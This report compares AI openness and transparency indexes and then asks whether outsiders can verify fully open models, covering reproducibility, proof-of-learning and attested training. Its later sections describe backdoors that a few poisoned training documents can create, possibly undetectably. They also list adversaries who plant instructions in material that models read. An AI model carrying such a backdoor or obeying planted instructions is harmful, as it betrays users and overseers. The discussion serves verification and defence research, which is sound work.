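In *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, a guide on the European index's site, Kalra (2025) accepts that a lawyer, a musician and a scientist would each weight the features differently. Kalra explains that the index's weights follow the scientist's priorities and favour releases that other people can understand, audit and reproduce.

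A developer can satisfy the index's most consequential rule, on data, by publishing any one of four things that Blankvoort (2026) distinguishes in *Assessing data transparency*: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, or the full dataset. A list of sources may be enough for a publisher to see whether a developer used its books, but it is of little use to a researcher looking for exam questions in the training text. Blankvoort acknowledges this and advises people to check whether a model labelled "open-data" has the details they need. The index is stricter about fine-tuned models, whose developers must also disclose the data from every earlier round of fine-tuning.

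### Eighteen points from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis (2025) designed a simpler score, which its staff assign using what the developer has published. It has six parts, each worth 0 to 3 points. Two parts cover the weights, two the training data and two the training method. In each pair, one part covers how much the developer makes available or discloses, and the other mainly covers what people may do with it.

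| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | No weights, no API | API that hides some tokens | API that shows all tokens | Downloadable weights |
| Licence for weights | No weights or no commercial use | Commercial use with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
| Access to data | Little or no disclosure | Partial details of sources | Full details, and a substantial part shared | All data |
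| Licence for data | No commercial use, or little data shared | Commercial use with attribution | Commercial use without attribution | No meaningful limits |
| Disclosure of method | Little or none | Architecture | Some technical details | All key details |
| Training code | None | Software frameworks named and available | Complete code or guide | The same, with commercial use |

In its *Openness Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis scores the data for pre-training and for later training separately and averages the two scores. It then adds the scores for the six parts, divides the total by the maximum of 18 and multiplies by 100.

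Olmo 3 gets full marks for everything except the licence on its data, which requires people to credit the source. Its total is 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 16 points out of 18, or 89 out of 100. An open-weight model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, whose developer disclosed nothing else, would get 3 + 3 = 6 points, or 33 out of 100. A closed model whose API hides some of its output, usually its reasoning, gets 1 point, or 6 out of 100, as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano do.

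Artificial Analysis gives the individual marks for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, so its score can be checked. The model got 3 and 2 for its weights, 2 and 1 for its data, and 3 and 1 for its method. These add up to 12 points, or 67, which matches the score the company announced.

In practice, the highest score is 89 out of 100. In early December 2026, 14 models were tied at 89 in Artificial Analysis's public table, with identical marks for their data. The company's specification names no model that earned more than one point for its data licence. A developer can seldom remove every condition on the use of other people's text, so a model trained on the open web probably can't earn the last 11 points.

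Averaging the two kinds of data also means that a developer that published all its fine-tuning data under an attribution licence, and none of its pre-training data, would get half of the available credit for access to data, even though the fine-tuning set may be a tiny fraction of the size of the pre-training set. One argument for this rule is that fine-tuning data strongly affects when a model refuses a request, but someone searching for leaked medical records would want the pre-training data.

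### What adding points does

Suppose a research institute publishes a model's weights, data and training code but forbids commercial use of the weights. The data carries an attribution licence, and businesses may use the code. Under Artificial Analysis's scoring rules, the model would get 72, more than twice the score of a freely usable open-weight model with no other disclosures.

| Part | Olmo 3 | Free weights, nothing else | Institute's research model | Closed model with a limited API |
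|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Licence for weights | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to data | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Licence for data | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disclosure of method | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Training code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total out of 18 | 16 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| Score out of 100 | 89 | 33 | 72 | 6 |

A scientist who wants to study training should prefer the institute's model, but a hospital company could not lawfully build a product on it, despite its higher score. The Model Openness Framework would not place either model in a class, because the institute's licence does not qualify and the other model is missing documents.

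The institute could withhold the weights, offer no API, and still score 56 for its data, method and code. Single ladders of openness have no place for such a release, so being able to score it is an advantage of adding points. But a model that nobody outside the institute can run would then rank above one that anyone can download and use.

Equal totals can be just as misleading. A company gets 6 points if it publishes its complete training method and code but no weights or data, which teaches competitors how to train a model. Another company gets the same 6 points for publishing only its weights under the MIT licence, which gives the public a model to use. Artificial Analysis reduces the problem by publishing the marks for each part and plotting availability (the two marks for weights) against transparency (the other four). Readers would do better to start with that chart than with the total.

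The step that matters most for misuse is moving from a full API to downloadable weights, because the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. This step adds only one point for access. A permissive licence then adds three more. Removing the attribution requirement from a dataset would add two points, although it would hardly change what a criminal could do.

### Four models compared

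Of BLOOM, gpt-oss, Olmo and Apertus, only BLOOM was in the sample of Eiras and colleagues. OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a public consortium.

| Model | Eiras and colleagues, 2024 | European Open Source AI Index, 27 August 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM or BLOOMZ | Weights D4; most code C5 | 3rd of 123 | Not among the 15 highest |
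| gpt-oss | Not rated | 61st | At least 33 |
| OLMo | Not rated | 4th | 89, joint first |
| Apertus | Not rated | 2nd | 89, joint first |

BLOOM's RAIL licence forbids certain harmful uses, which keeps the model out of every class in the Model Openness Framework but barely affects its rating under three other schemes. Eiras and colleagues don't consider forbidden uses. They place the weights one level below the top only because anyone who modifies BLOOM must pass on the same restrictions. The European index lists both Apache 2.0 and RAIL for BLOOMZ. RAIL is not an approved open source licence, so BLOOMZ cannot get full marks for licensing, but it still comes third because licensing is one feature among many. Under the rules of Artificial Analysis, BLOOM would probably lose one point out of 18 for the use restrictions.

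gpt-oss's position depends on how much credit a scheme gives for documents. Artificial Analysis gives it full marks for its weights and their licence, gives it no points for either kind of data, and describes the rest of its disclosure as minimal. This guarantees a score of at least 33. OpenAI's model card also describes the architecture, which should earn one more point and raise the score to 39.

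In the European index, the same release ranks near the middle, ahead of DeepSeek R1 and well ahead of Llama 4. The index's *GPT OSS* entry links to one download as evidence for both the base model's weights and the finished model's weights. The index's rules allow this where the distinction does not apply, so a single file can satisfy two features. The entry also links to the same OpenAI document under both hardware and preprint, and lists a model card. It has no evidence for data, training code or the data sheet. OpenAI thus appears to get credit for several features by uploading the weights and writing a good report.

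Artificial Analysis gives Olmo 3 and Apertus the same score, 89, which is the highest any developer has received. The European index ranks Apertus second and OLMo fourth, with BLOOMZ between them. Its scores can differ where those from Artificial Analysis tie because it includes items that Artificial Analysis leaves out, such as a peer-reviewed paper and a standard data sheet. Requiring a peer-reviewed paper favours older models because review takes months, which may help explain why BLOOMZ, a 2023 model, outranks Olmo 3. The K2 models, which also score 89 with Artificial Analysis, rank 13th in the European index.

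Small differences near the top of the European Open Source AI Index deserve little trust. In August 2025 it ranked OLMo 2 first, followed by YuLan, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, and BLOOMZ. Apertus was fourth on 3 July 2026 and second by 27 August. The listed version was the same on both dates, so the change must have come from the evidence or the grading. Large gaps are more informative. Dingemanse (2024) wrote a guide comparing BLOOMZ with Llama 3.1 because the developers of both call them open source, but the two are 86 places apart in the August 2026 list.

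The schemes would also treat partial disclosure of the data differently. A developer that published only a detailed list of its sources would satisfy Blankvoort's rule for the European index. Artificial Analysis would give it one point out of three for access to data and none for the data licence. This is the clearest difference of principle between the two schemes. Artificial Analysis's stricter rule is better for anyone who wants to audit a model.

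### No points for safety

None of the six parts of the Artificial Analysis score measures safety testing or a model's behaviour, and neither does any feature of the European index. The index's contributors ask whether a model card gives insight into the model's evaluation, but that evaluation need not concern safety. The same is true of the Model Openness Framework. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a separate project with a different purpose, and grades companies on 100 kinds of disclosure.

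Suppose someone fine-tunes Olmo 3 to answer every harmful request and publishes the new data, code and weights on the same terms as the original. The altered model might be much more dangerous, but it would also score 89 because its makers would have been equally open about it.

Eiras and colleagues come closest to scoring safety, with one component for automated safety-testing code and another for safety-testing data. Both components record whether the developer released the tests, not how the model performed on them. Of the 40 models, five had automated safety tests, all with private code. Thirteen had safety datasets, four of them public. For each component, they marked the remaining models "not applicable".

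This way of recording tests can make careful developers look worse. A company that runs safety tests and keeps them private gets the lowest level for that component, while a company with no such tests gets a neutral mark. Anyone who counted closed components could conclude that the company without tests was more open. Publishing safety tests is useful because outsiders can then find their weaknesses, but a private test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is still better than no test.

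Artificial Analysis also gives no points for availability to a model with private weights and no public API, even if the developer restricted access for safety reasons. The company wrote at the launch that safety considerations could prevent a developer from sharing information, and that the index does not presume an "optimal" score. The charts on its site are less neutral, because they mark a "most attractive quadrant" for combinations of availability and transparency. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a model to build on, but it is a poor guide to whether a developer should release a hazardous model.

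The European index has a similar tension. In the guide on weighting, Kalra writes that full public openness might invite exploitation of security-critical systems, and that controlled transparency inside an organisation suits them better. At the end of the guide, Kalra writes that openness "must be complete, not conditional." Both statements are defensible, the first for systems that attackers could exploit and the second for models whose makers claim to be open. A single ranking cannot reflect both, because every withheld component lowers a model's rank.

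### Openness and capability in 2026

In May 2024 the most open models were also the weakest. Eiras and colleagues compared the share of each model's components that were closed with its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Google's T5 had a rating of 877 and EleutherAI's Pythia had 896, against 1,259 for GPT-4. But T5 dated from 2019, and both models were small. Llama 3, which had downloadable weights but closed training data, had reached 1,210, so the large gap was between models with open training data and the rest.

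Open-weight models have since stayed close to the best closed models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability, on 1 September 2026. Closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four. Mozilla also estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, based on trends in the length of task that models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. The research group Epoch AI put the average delay at four months.

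The gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the task. On a test of computer terminal tasks, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's closed Sol scored 88.8. Closed models led more clearly in professional knowledge work and in finding details in very long documents. On one such retrieval test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

None of these capable models came with open data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla's presentation is slightly confused, because it lists the ten points of the initiative's older definition for ordinary software, which has no rule about training data. The requirement comes from the separate AI definition of 2024 and is fairly lenient, since it accepts a detailed description of the data.

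The finding applies to the 16 releases that Mozilla considered notable, and some developers publish far more. In the introduction to the same report, Mozilla's technology chief praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code. The most open models are a different group from the most capable ones.

It is harder to establish how far behind the fully open models are. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis's openness table listed no Intelligence Index result for any of the 14 models tied at 89. The next model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had an openness score of 83 and an Intelligence Index of 14. That result can't be compared with Mozilla's September figures, because Artificial Analysis had moved from version 4 of the index to version 5 in between. The European index leaves ability out of its ranking and instead sorts models into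 three broad performance classes. Kalra (2025) defines the top class, "Latest", as a small selection of state-of-the-art models. The index puts gpt-oss in that class and BLOOMZ one class lower, although BLOOMZ ranks higher on openness.

Laboratories probably withhold training data for financial reasons, since there is no technical reason why publishing it should make a model worse. Those that can afford the largest training runs have the most to lose if rivals learn how they built their models and copyright holders learn which sources they used. Users have not insisted on more disclosure. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models had an approved open source licence,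 but adds that such a licence does not mean a model meets the Initiative's AI definition.

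## The 2025 transparency index and developers who release weights

A developer can release a model's weights while saying little about how it made them, or it can keep the weights private and describe its work in detail. Openness scores mostly reward the first developer. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people build products on.) The index grades companies on what they tell the public about how they build, test and monitor their models, whether or not anyone can download them.

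*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines openness as public access to at least a model's weights, and transparency as public access to information. Only one of its 100 indicators measures whether the weights are public. Another measures whether a third party has direct access to the training data, so a company can earn that point without publishing the data.

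### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The indicators fall into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, including data sources, computing power, energy and cost. Another 30 cover the model's design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The remaining 36, called "downstream", cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles reports of misuse.

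Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point, with no partial credit. A company therefore gets as many points for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to each fill in a report on their flagship model, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public documents, and used an AI agent to look for material they had missed. Two people then independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. After seeing their draft scores, the companies could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

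A company earns a point by making a sufficiently specific statement, which can sometimes be an admission that it lacks the information. For example, a developer that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the cloud provider that does. This rule is reasonable because outsiders learn whom to ask, but it means that a company with a high score hasn't always disclosed much.

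### Five open-weight developers and eight closed ones

| Developer and flagship model | Weights | Main customers | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | Businesses | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | Both | Index team | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Both | Company | 41 |
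| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | Businesses | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Both | Index team | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | Consumers | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | Both | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | Both | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | Consumers | Index team | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | Both | Index team | 14 |

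The five open-weight developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones 35, but the open-weight developers have the lower median, at 32 compared with 37. Scores vary widely in both groups, from 26 to 95 among open-weight developers and from 14 to 72 among closed ones.

Wan and colleagues split the open-weight developers into two groups and write that IBM and AI21 Labs average 82.5, more than three times the 25.3 average of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. The final scores give averages of 80.5 and about 30, a ratio of 2.7. The paper's introduction has the right numbers, 81 and 30. The others are probably left over from an earlier round of scoring, since the paper also gives Meta 28 points in one place and 31 in another. The two groups are still clearly separated, with a gap of 34 points between AI21 Labs and DeepSeek. But the researchers chose the groups after seeing the scores, and two companies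 are too few to tell us much about open-weight developers in general.

### What the high scorers published

IBM earned all 34 upstream points. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data and the only one to release code that others could use to train and run its model. It also disclosed that the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3 cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pre-training run. IBM tailored its answers to the scoring criteria. According to Wan and colleagues, almost all its answers copied the format of the examples they had sent out. Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with both IBM and Google. The researchers say these did not affect the scores, and Google's score of 41 does not suggest favouritism.

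AI21 Labs scored less evenly, earning 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its data but none of the five for the data's size, make-up and availability.

Writer kept its weights private, so the Model Openness Framework would not assign its model a class. The company still earned every point in the index for computing power and usage data, and it reported a cost of $7–8 million for its model. Writer disclosed more about what went into its model than Meta did about Llama 4, which anyone can download.

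All three companies sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on its legal and technical risks, so the bank has reason to ask where the model's data came from, which most people who chat with a model never do. This is a plausible explanation for the three companies' scores, but Amazon also sells its models to businesses and scored only 39, and one company that refused to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies.

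### Why Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored low

These three companies disclosed most of what a programmer needs to run their models. Each earned three of the four points for basic information about the model, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. Releasing the weights earns some of those points almost automatically. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave DeepSeek the point for a detailed description of its architecture because the company had uploaded a configuration file.

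The three companies said much less about the rest of their work. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* credits Alibaba with disclosing that it trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and with naming the older models that generated synthetic text. But Alibaba didn't name any public dataset or describe its web crawling. It also didn't report how much the training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model, as it had for Qwen 2. None of the 13 companies reported this overlap, so buyers can't tell how much of a good test score comes from memorization.

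Alibaba and DeepSeek did not write their own reports, which may have lowered their scores. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54, against 25 for the other six. Companies could use their reports to publish facts that no search would have found, such as an organisation chart. The gap may instead exist because the companies that refused are more secretive. A missing report can't explain Meta's score of 31, because Meta submitted one. It never published a technical report for Llama 4.

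### Does openness go with transparency?

Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. The second claim is secure, because one open developer with low transparency would be enough to establish it, and there are three. A company can also be fairly transparent without releasing its weights, as Writer is.

The correlation is much weaker without IBM. The open-weight average drops from 50 to 39, only four points above the closed average. Comparing each of the five open-weight developers with each of the eight closed ones gives 40 pairs. The open-weight developer scores higher in 24 of them, compared with about 20 expected if releasing weights made no difference.

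The type of customer seems to matter more than whether a developer releases weights. Among the nine companies that don't sell mainly to businesses, the open-weight developers average 30 and the closed ones 28. Among the four that do, the open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, average 80.5 and the closed ones, Writer and Amazon, 55.5. Nearly all of the open-weight developers' overall advantage comes from these four companies, which are too few to establish a rule.

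Part of the advantage also comes from how the index awards points. An open-weight developer automatically gets the point for open weights, and usually a few more for facts anyone can read from the files. These points are deserved, but they don't show that a company willing to release its weights is more willing to discuss its practices.

The index also leaves out the developers that would best test the claim. Wan and colleagues exclude non-profit and academic groups because these groups' practices differ from those of companies, so the 2025 round omits the makers of fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus. These developers would probably score well on the upstream indicators, and including them might make the correlation much stronger. Without them, the index mostly compares companies that release weights with companies that don't.

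### Comparing 2025 with earlier rounds

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the 14 that took part published much new material.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, adapted 36 old ones and kept only nine unchanged. They deliberately made some indicators stricter; previously, a company could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". The list of companies also changed, and 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That page lists no round after December 2025, so the newest scores describe models that were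 flagships in May 2025.

Some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before, which is better evidence of a decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. It had published the kinds of harmful requests that Llama 2 should refuse, but published no equivalent for Llama 4. Other companies improved, with IBM's score rising from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72.

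Mistral comes closest to a test of how a change in release policy affects a company's transparency. Its flagship in the 2024 round, Mistral 7B, had open weights, and its 2025 flagship was closed. The company's score fell from 55 to 18, and it lost all 15 of its upstream points. This fits the idea that more open developers are also more transparent. But Mistral also stopped writing its own report in 2025, and the indicators became stricter that year, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from closing the weights.

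In all three rounds, open-weight developers had a higher average score than closed developers, the top-scoring company had an open-weight flagship model, and the lowest-scoring company had a closed one. This consistency gives the pattern some support, but less than three independent studies would, because many of the same companies appear in each round.

### Risks and safeguards

Four smaller groups of indicators matter more for safety than the total score. "Risks" covers which dangers the company considered, whether it tested for them before release, and who outside the company took part. "Safeguards in the model" covers which protections the company added in training, whether they worked, and how it prevents theft of the weights. "Safeguards in use" covers protections and guidance for products built on the model. "Monitoring" covers what happens after release, such as whether outsiders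 can report a flaw without fear of a lawsuit. The table shows the share of available points that each set of companies earned.

| Companies | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Safeguards in use | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five open-weight developers | 40% | 32% | 64% | 40% |
| The same without IBM | 25% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | 13% | 7% | 40% | 10% |
| All eight closed developers | 28% | 40% | 83% | 45% |

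Open-weight developers lead only on risks, and that lead depends on IBM. They trail on both kinds of safeguard and slightly on monitoring. The three best-known open-weight developers do far worse than the closed average on all four. This is worrying because developers can't add protections to copies people have already downloaded. Users of those copies therefore have a greater need to know how well the built-in protections work, but they got less information about them.

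Closed developers can score poorly too. Midjourney and xAI earned no points for risks or for safeguards in the model. Only four of the 13 companies ran risk tests before release and published the results at the time, while 12 published tests of their models' abilities. The four were IBM and AI21 Labs, which had open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not.

A company with a low disclosure score may still have worked on safety. Alibaba got zero for all ten indicators on risks and safeguards in the model. Yet its technical report, which the index team quotes, describes labelling more than 30 trillion tokens of training text by several criteria, including safety. Alibaba got no credit for this because it did not list the risks it had in mind or report any test of the result. DeepSeek earned a point for listing risks, including false answers, privacy, copyright and bias, but none for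 testing them.

A high score also doesn't prove that a company took many precautions. Under the scoring notes in the Stanford CRFM report on Alibaba, developers earn points for saying they skip a precaution. A company would earn seven of those ten points, as many as Anthropic and OpenAI did, if it announced that no outsider had tested its model, that it had hired nobody to assess risks, that it took no steps in training to reduce them, and that it did not protect its weights from theft. The rule makes sense in a transparency index, since customers can avoid a company that admits to all this, but it means the score can't serve as a safety rating.

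The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks experts to grade companies on safety itself. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D-, but xAI, whose flagship model is closed, also received a D. These grades agree with the transparency scores on risk, but the two aren't fully independent. The institute attributes the gap between high and low grades partly to limited disclosure, and experts have little choice but to mark down a company whose safety tests they can't see.

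## Whether outsiders can verify a fully open model

A published training dataset is good evidence about a model only if the developer trained the model on it. Openness schemes check that the files exist, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index checks that a company has made a statement. Neither confirms that the published data and code produced the published weights. For the largest models, nobody outside the developer can currently confirm this.

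Zingg, Tramèr and two other computer scientists at ETH Zurich reviewed existing research in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026) and concluded that fully open models do not earn trust the way open source software does. ETH Zurich co-leads Apertus, one of the most open models available.

### The many-eyes argument

Most people who run Linux have never read its source code, but they have good reason to trust it. Thousands of programmers can read the code, many of them do, and no single employer could silence them all. According to the "many-eyes" principle, enough independent reviewers will make every bug easy to find. Users don't need to be experts, because one competent sceptic can warn everyone, as happened with the XZ backdoor in 2024. A company that expects strangers to read its code also has a reason not to hide spyware in it. Anyone who suspects that a downloaded program differs from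 the published code can rebuild it and compare.

A fully open model seems to deserve the same trust because its developer has published the data, code and weights and invited anyone to look for faults.

Even for software, the evidence that openness improves security is mixed. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities, and they note that some bugs in open code went unnoticed for years. They accept that people who make the effort can check open source software, but they find four differences that make models much harder to check and repair.

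### Rebuilding a program and retraining a model

A sceptic can check a program by downloading its source code, building it with the same tools in a controlled environment, and comparing the result with the official program bit by bit. If the developers have set up a "reproducible build", the two files match exactly. Even one hidden line of code would normally make them differ. The check usually takes little effort.

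Suppose a sceptic tries to verify a language model by retraining it. They download the dataset and training code, rent a large cluster of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), and start the run. Weeks later, they have weights that differ from the official ones. They can conclude very little from the mismatch, because the weights would have differed even if the developer had been honest.

The differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava,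 Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that models trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU diverged even with the same software version and random seed. Such models can be equally accurate overall but disagree on many individual predictions.

The other obstacle is the computing power needed to repeat the training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main training runs for its two models took about 2 million GPU-hours. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, accounted for at least 1.5 million. A university group with eight of the same chips would need about 21 years to repeat that model's run. This would repeat only the upgrade from Apertus 1.0, whose original training used more than four times as much electricity.

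Outsiders can retrain part of a model and check whether the result is roughly right. This might expose a developer that published the wrong dataset altogether, but it would probably miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that a few poisoned documents can be enough to create one, and ordinary differences between training runs could easily hide the effect of so few documents.

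### Patches, bystanders and unreadable weights

The second difference is that models are hard to patch. A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Developers can try to fix a model by fine-tuning it, but this often fails to remove the bad behaviour and sometimes only makes it harder to detect. Retraining from scratch is more reliable, but far too expensive to do every time someone finds a flaw. Developers also have no established way to update downloaded copies, and an update may not work on a copy that its owner has fine-tuned.

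Third, the harm can fall on people who never use the model. A company installs a security update to protect itself. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack has no reason to install an update that would stop them, and the victims gain nothing by updating their own copies. The contrast isn't perfect, since criminals also use hacked computers to attack third parties, but the owner of a hacked computer usually wants to fix it.

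The fourth difference is low interpretability, since nobody can read weights the way programmers read code. The training data is readable, but there is too much of it. Apertus 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop tens of thousands of years. Search tools can find a known phrase, but they are much worse at finding a backdoor whose form nobody knows. In theory, a developer can plant a backdoor that is provably undetectable to people who have the weights. If reviewers find poisoned text, they may not be able to tell whether the developer wrote it or unknowingly collected it from a website.

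Every open-weight model is hard to repair and can harm bystanders, whether or not its developer also publishes the data. The real objections to fuller release as a source of trust are that models are hard to reproduce and interpret, which prevents outsiders from getting the full value of the extra material.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

Researchers have proposed several ways to link weights to data without relying on the developer's word. None is ready for the largest models.

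In proof-of-learning (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a developer keeps a log of the model's weights at regular points in training and of the data used in between. A checker repeats some stretches of the training and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the recorded weights. A sound log would establish that the developer had done the training. But even honest repeats differ from the log, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, and it is hard to decide how much. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that dishonest developers could exploit this tolerance to get false logs accepted with less work than real training would take. The paper concluded that nobody can make the check provably robust until researchers understand training better.

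A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation produced the claimed result without revealing the private numbers in it. For a whole training run, it could establish that a particular dataset and procedure produced a particular model, even if the developer kept the data and weights secret. But proving a whole run is prohibitively slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a fairly simple image-recognition network.

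Liang and colleagues' method lets a developer prove how a model scores on an auditor's test. The developer first locks in the weights cryptographically, and the auditor chooses the test texts only afterward, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then proves what score the locked weights achieve. Proving the main operations took less than a minute for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof covers only the finished model's score, so a developer could pass after training on stolen data. The method is mainly useful for closed models, since anyone can test an open-weight model directly.

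Verifiable training deals with the rounding problem directly. In the version by Srivastava and colleagues, the developer calculates at higher precision than the final weights need, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the borderline cases. An auditor with a different GPU can then copy those choices and get identical weights. For each checkpoint, both sides store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If their final hashes differ, they find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge reruns only the disputed stretch. The method worked for GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, but the auditor had to repeat the whole training run.

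The company Gensyn has gone further with a 1.6-billion-parameter model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum, random draw and batch of data, so that NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors all produce exactly the same bits. They published the pre-training data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on their own computer and compare the result with the published hash.

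Few people could replay the whole run. At the published speeds, one NVIDIA H100 GPU would take about 15 minutes per step and more than two years for all the steps. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. This can work only if the volunteers cover every step, because a single step processes about 4.7 million tokens, enough to include a few poisoned documents. If volunteers checked a random tenth of the steps, a developer who cheated in just one would still have a 90% chance of escaping detection.

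Reproducibility also made training about five times slower. Gensyn trained its model on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, and the model performs worse. Auditors depend on Gensyn's software library, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary.

Attested training lets outsiders check that the published files match those used in training, without repeating the training run. The developer runs the training code inside a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. The chip hashes the code, and the code hashes the data it reads and the weights it produces. These hashes go into a report signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Outsiders can then hash the published files and compare the results with the report. If the developer has swapped a training document, the hashes won't match.

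People who rely on an attestation report don't have to trust the developer's account of the training run, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Researchers have so far demonstrated attested training only on small models and on fine-tuning, although Zingg and colleagues expect newer GPUs to ease the hardware limits. Attested training looks like the best prospect for verifying large models, because comparing a few hashes takes almost no computation.

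A perfect proof of training would still not show that the data was harmless. Donaghy and colleagues overstate what an auditor of their model can learn when they write that the auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The auditor can be certain which documents the model was trained on, but would still have to work out what the model learned from them.

### Who gains from each released part

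Zingg and colleagues consider four kinds of adversary. A malicious user tries to get harmful answers out of a model, or plants instructions in material that other people's models will read. An outside poisoner publishes tainted text, hoping developers will collect it, or passes off an altered copy of a model as the original. A malicious insider works for an honest developer and sabotages the model. A dishonest developer deliberately releases a model that works against its users. The table shows which side each released part mainly helps.

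| Adversary | Weights | Data | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Attackers: they can study and alter the model, and nobody can withdraw it | Attackers, slightly: they can see where safety training is thin | Attackers, slightly: they can study the safeguards |
| Outside poisoner | Both: scanners can detect some poisoning, but impostors can alter and repost the file | Defenders, slightly: they can search for tainted text, but often miss it | Both: reviewers can find malicious code, but poisoners can learn what the filters miss |
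| Malicious insider | Defenders, slightly: outsiders can scan the model | Defenders, slightly: outsiders can search the data | Defenders: reviewers may notice manipulated code |
| Dishonest developer | Defenders: the developer cannot secretly swap the model | Defenders: they can look for test questions and private records | Defenders: they can review the code, but cannot confirm that the developer ran it |

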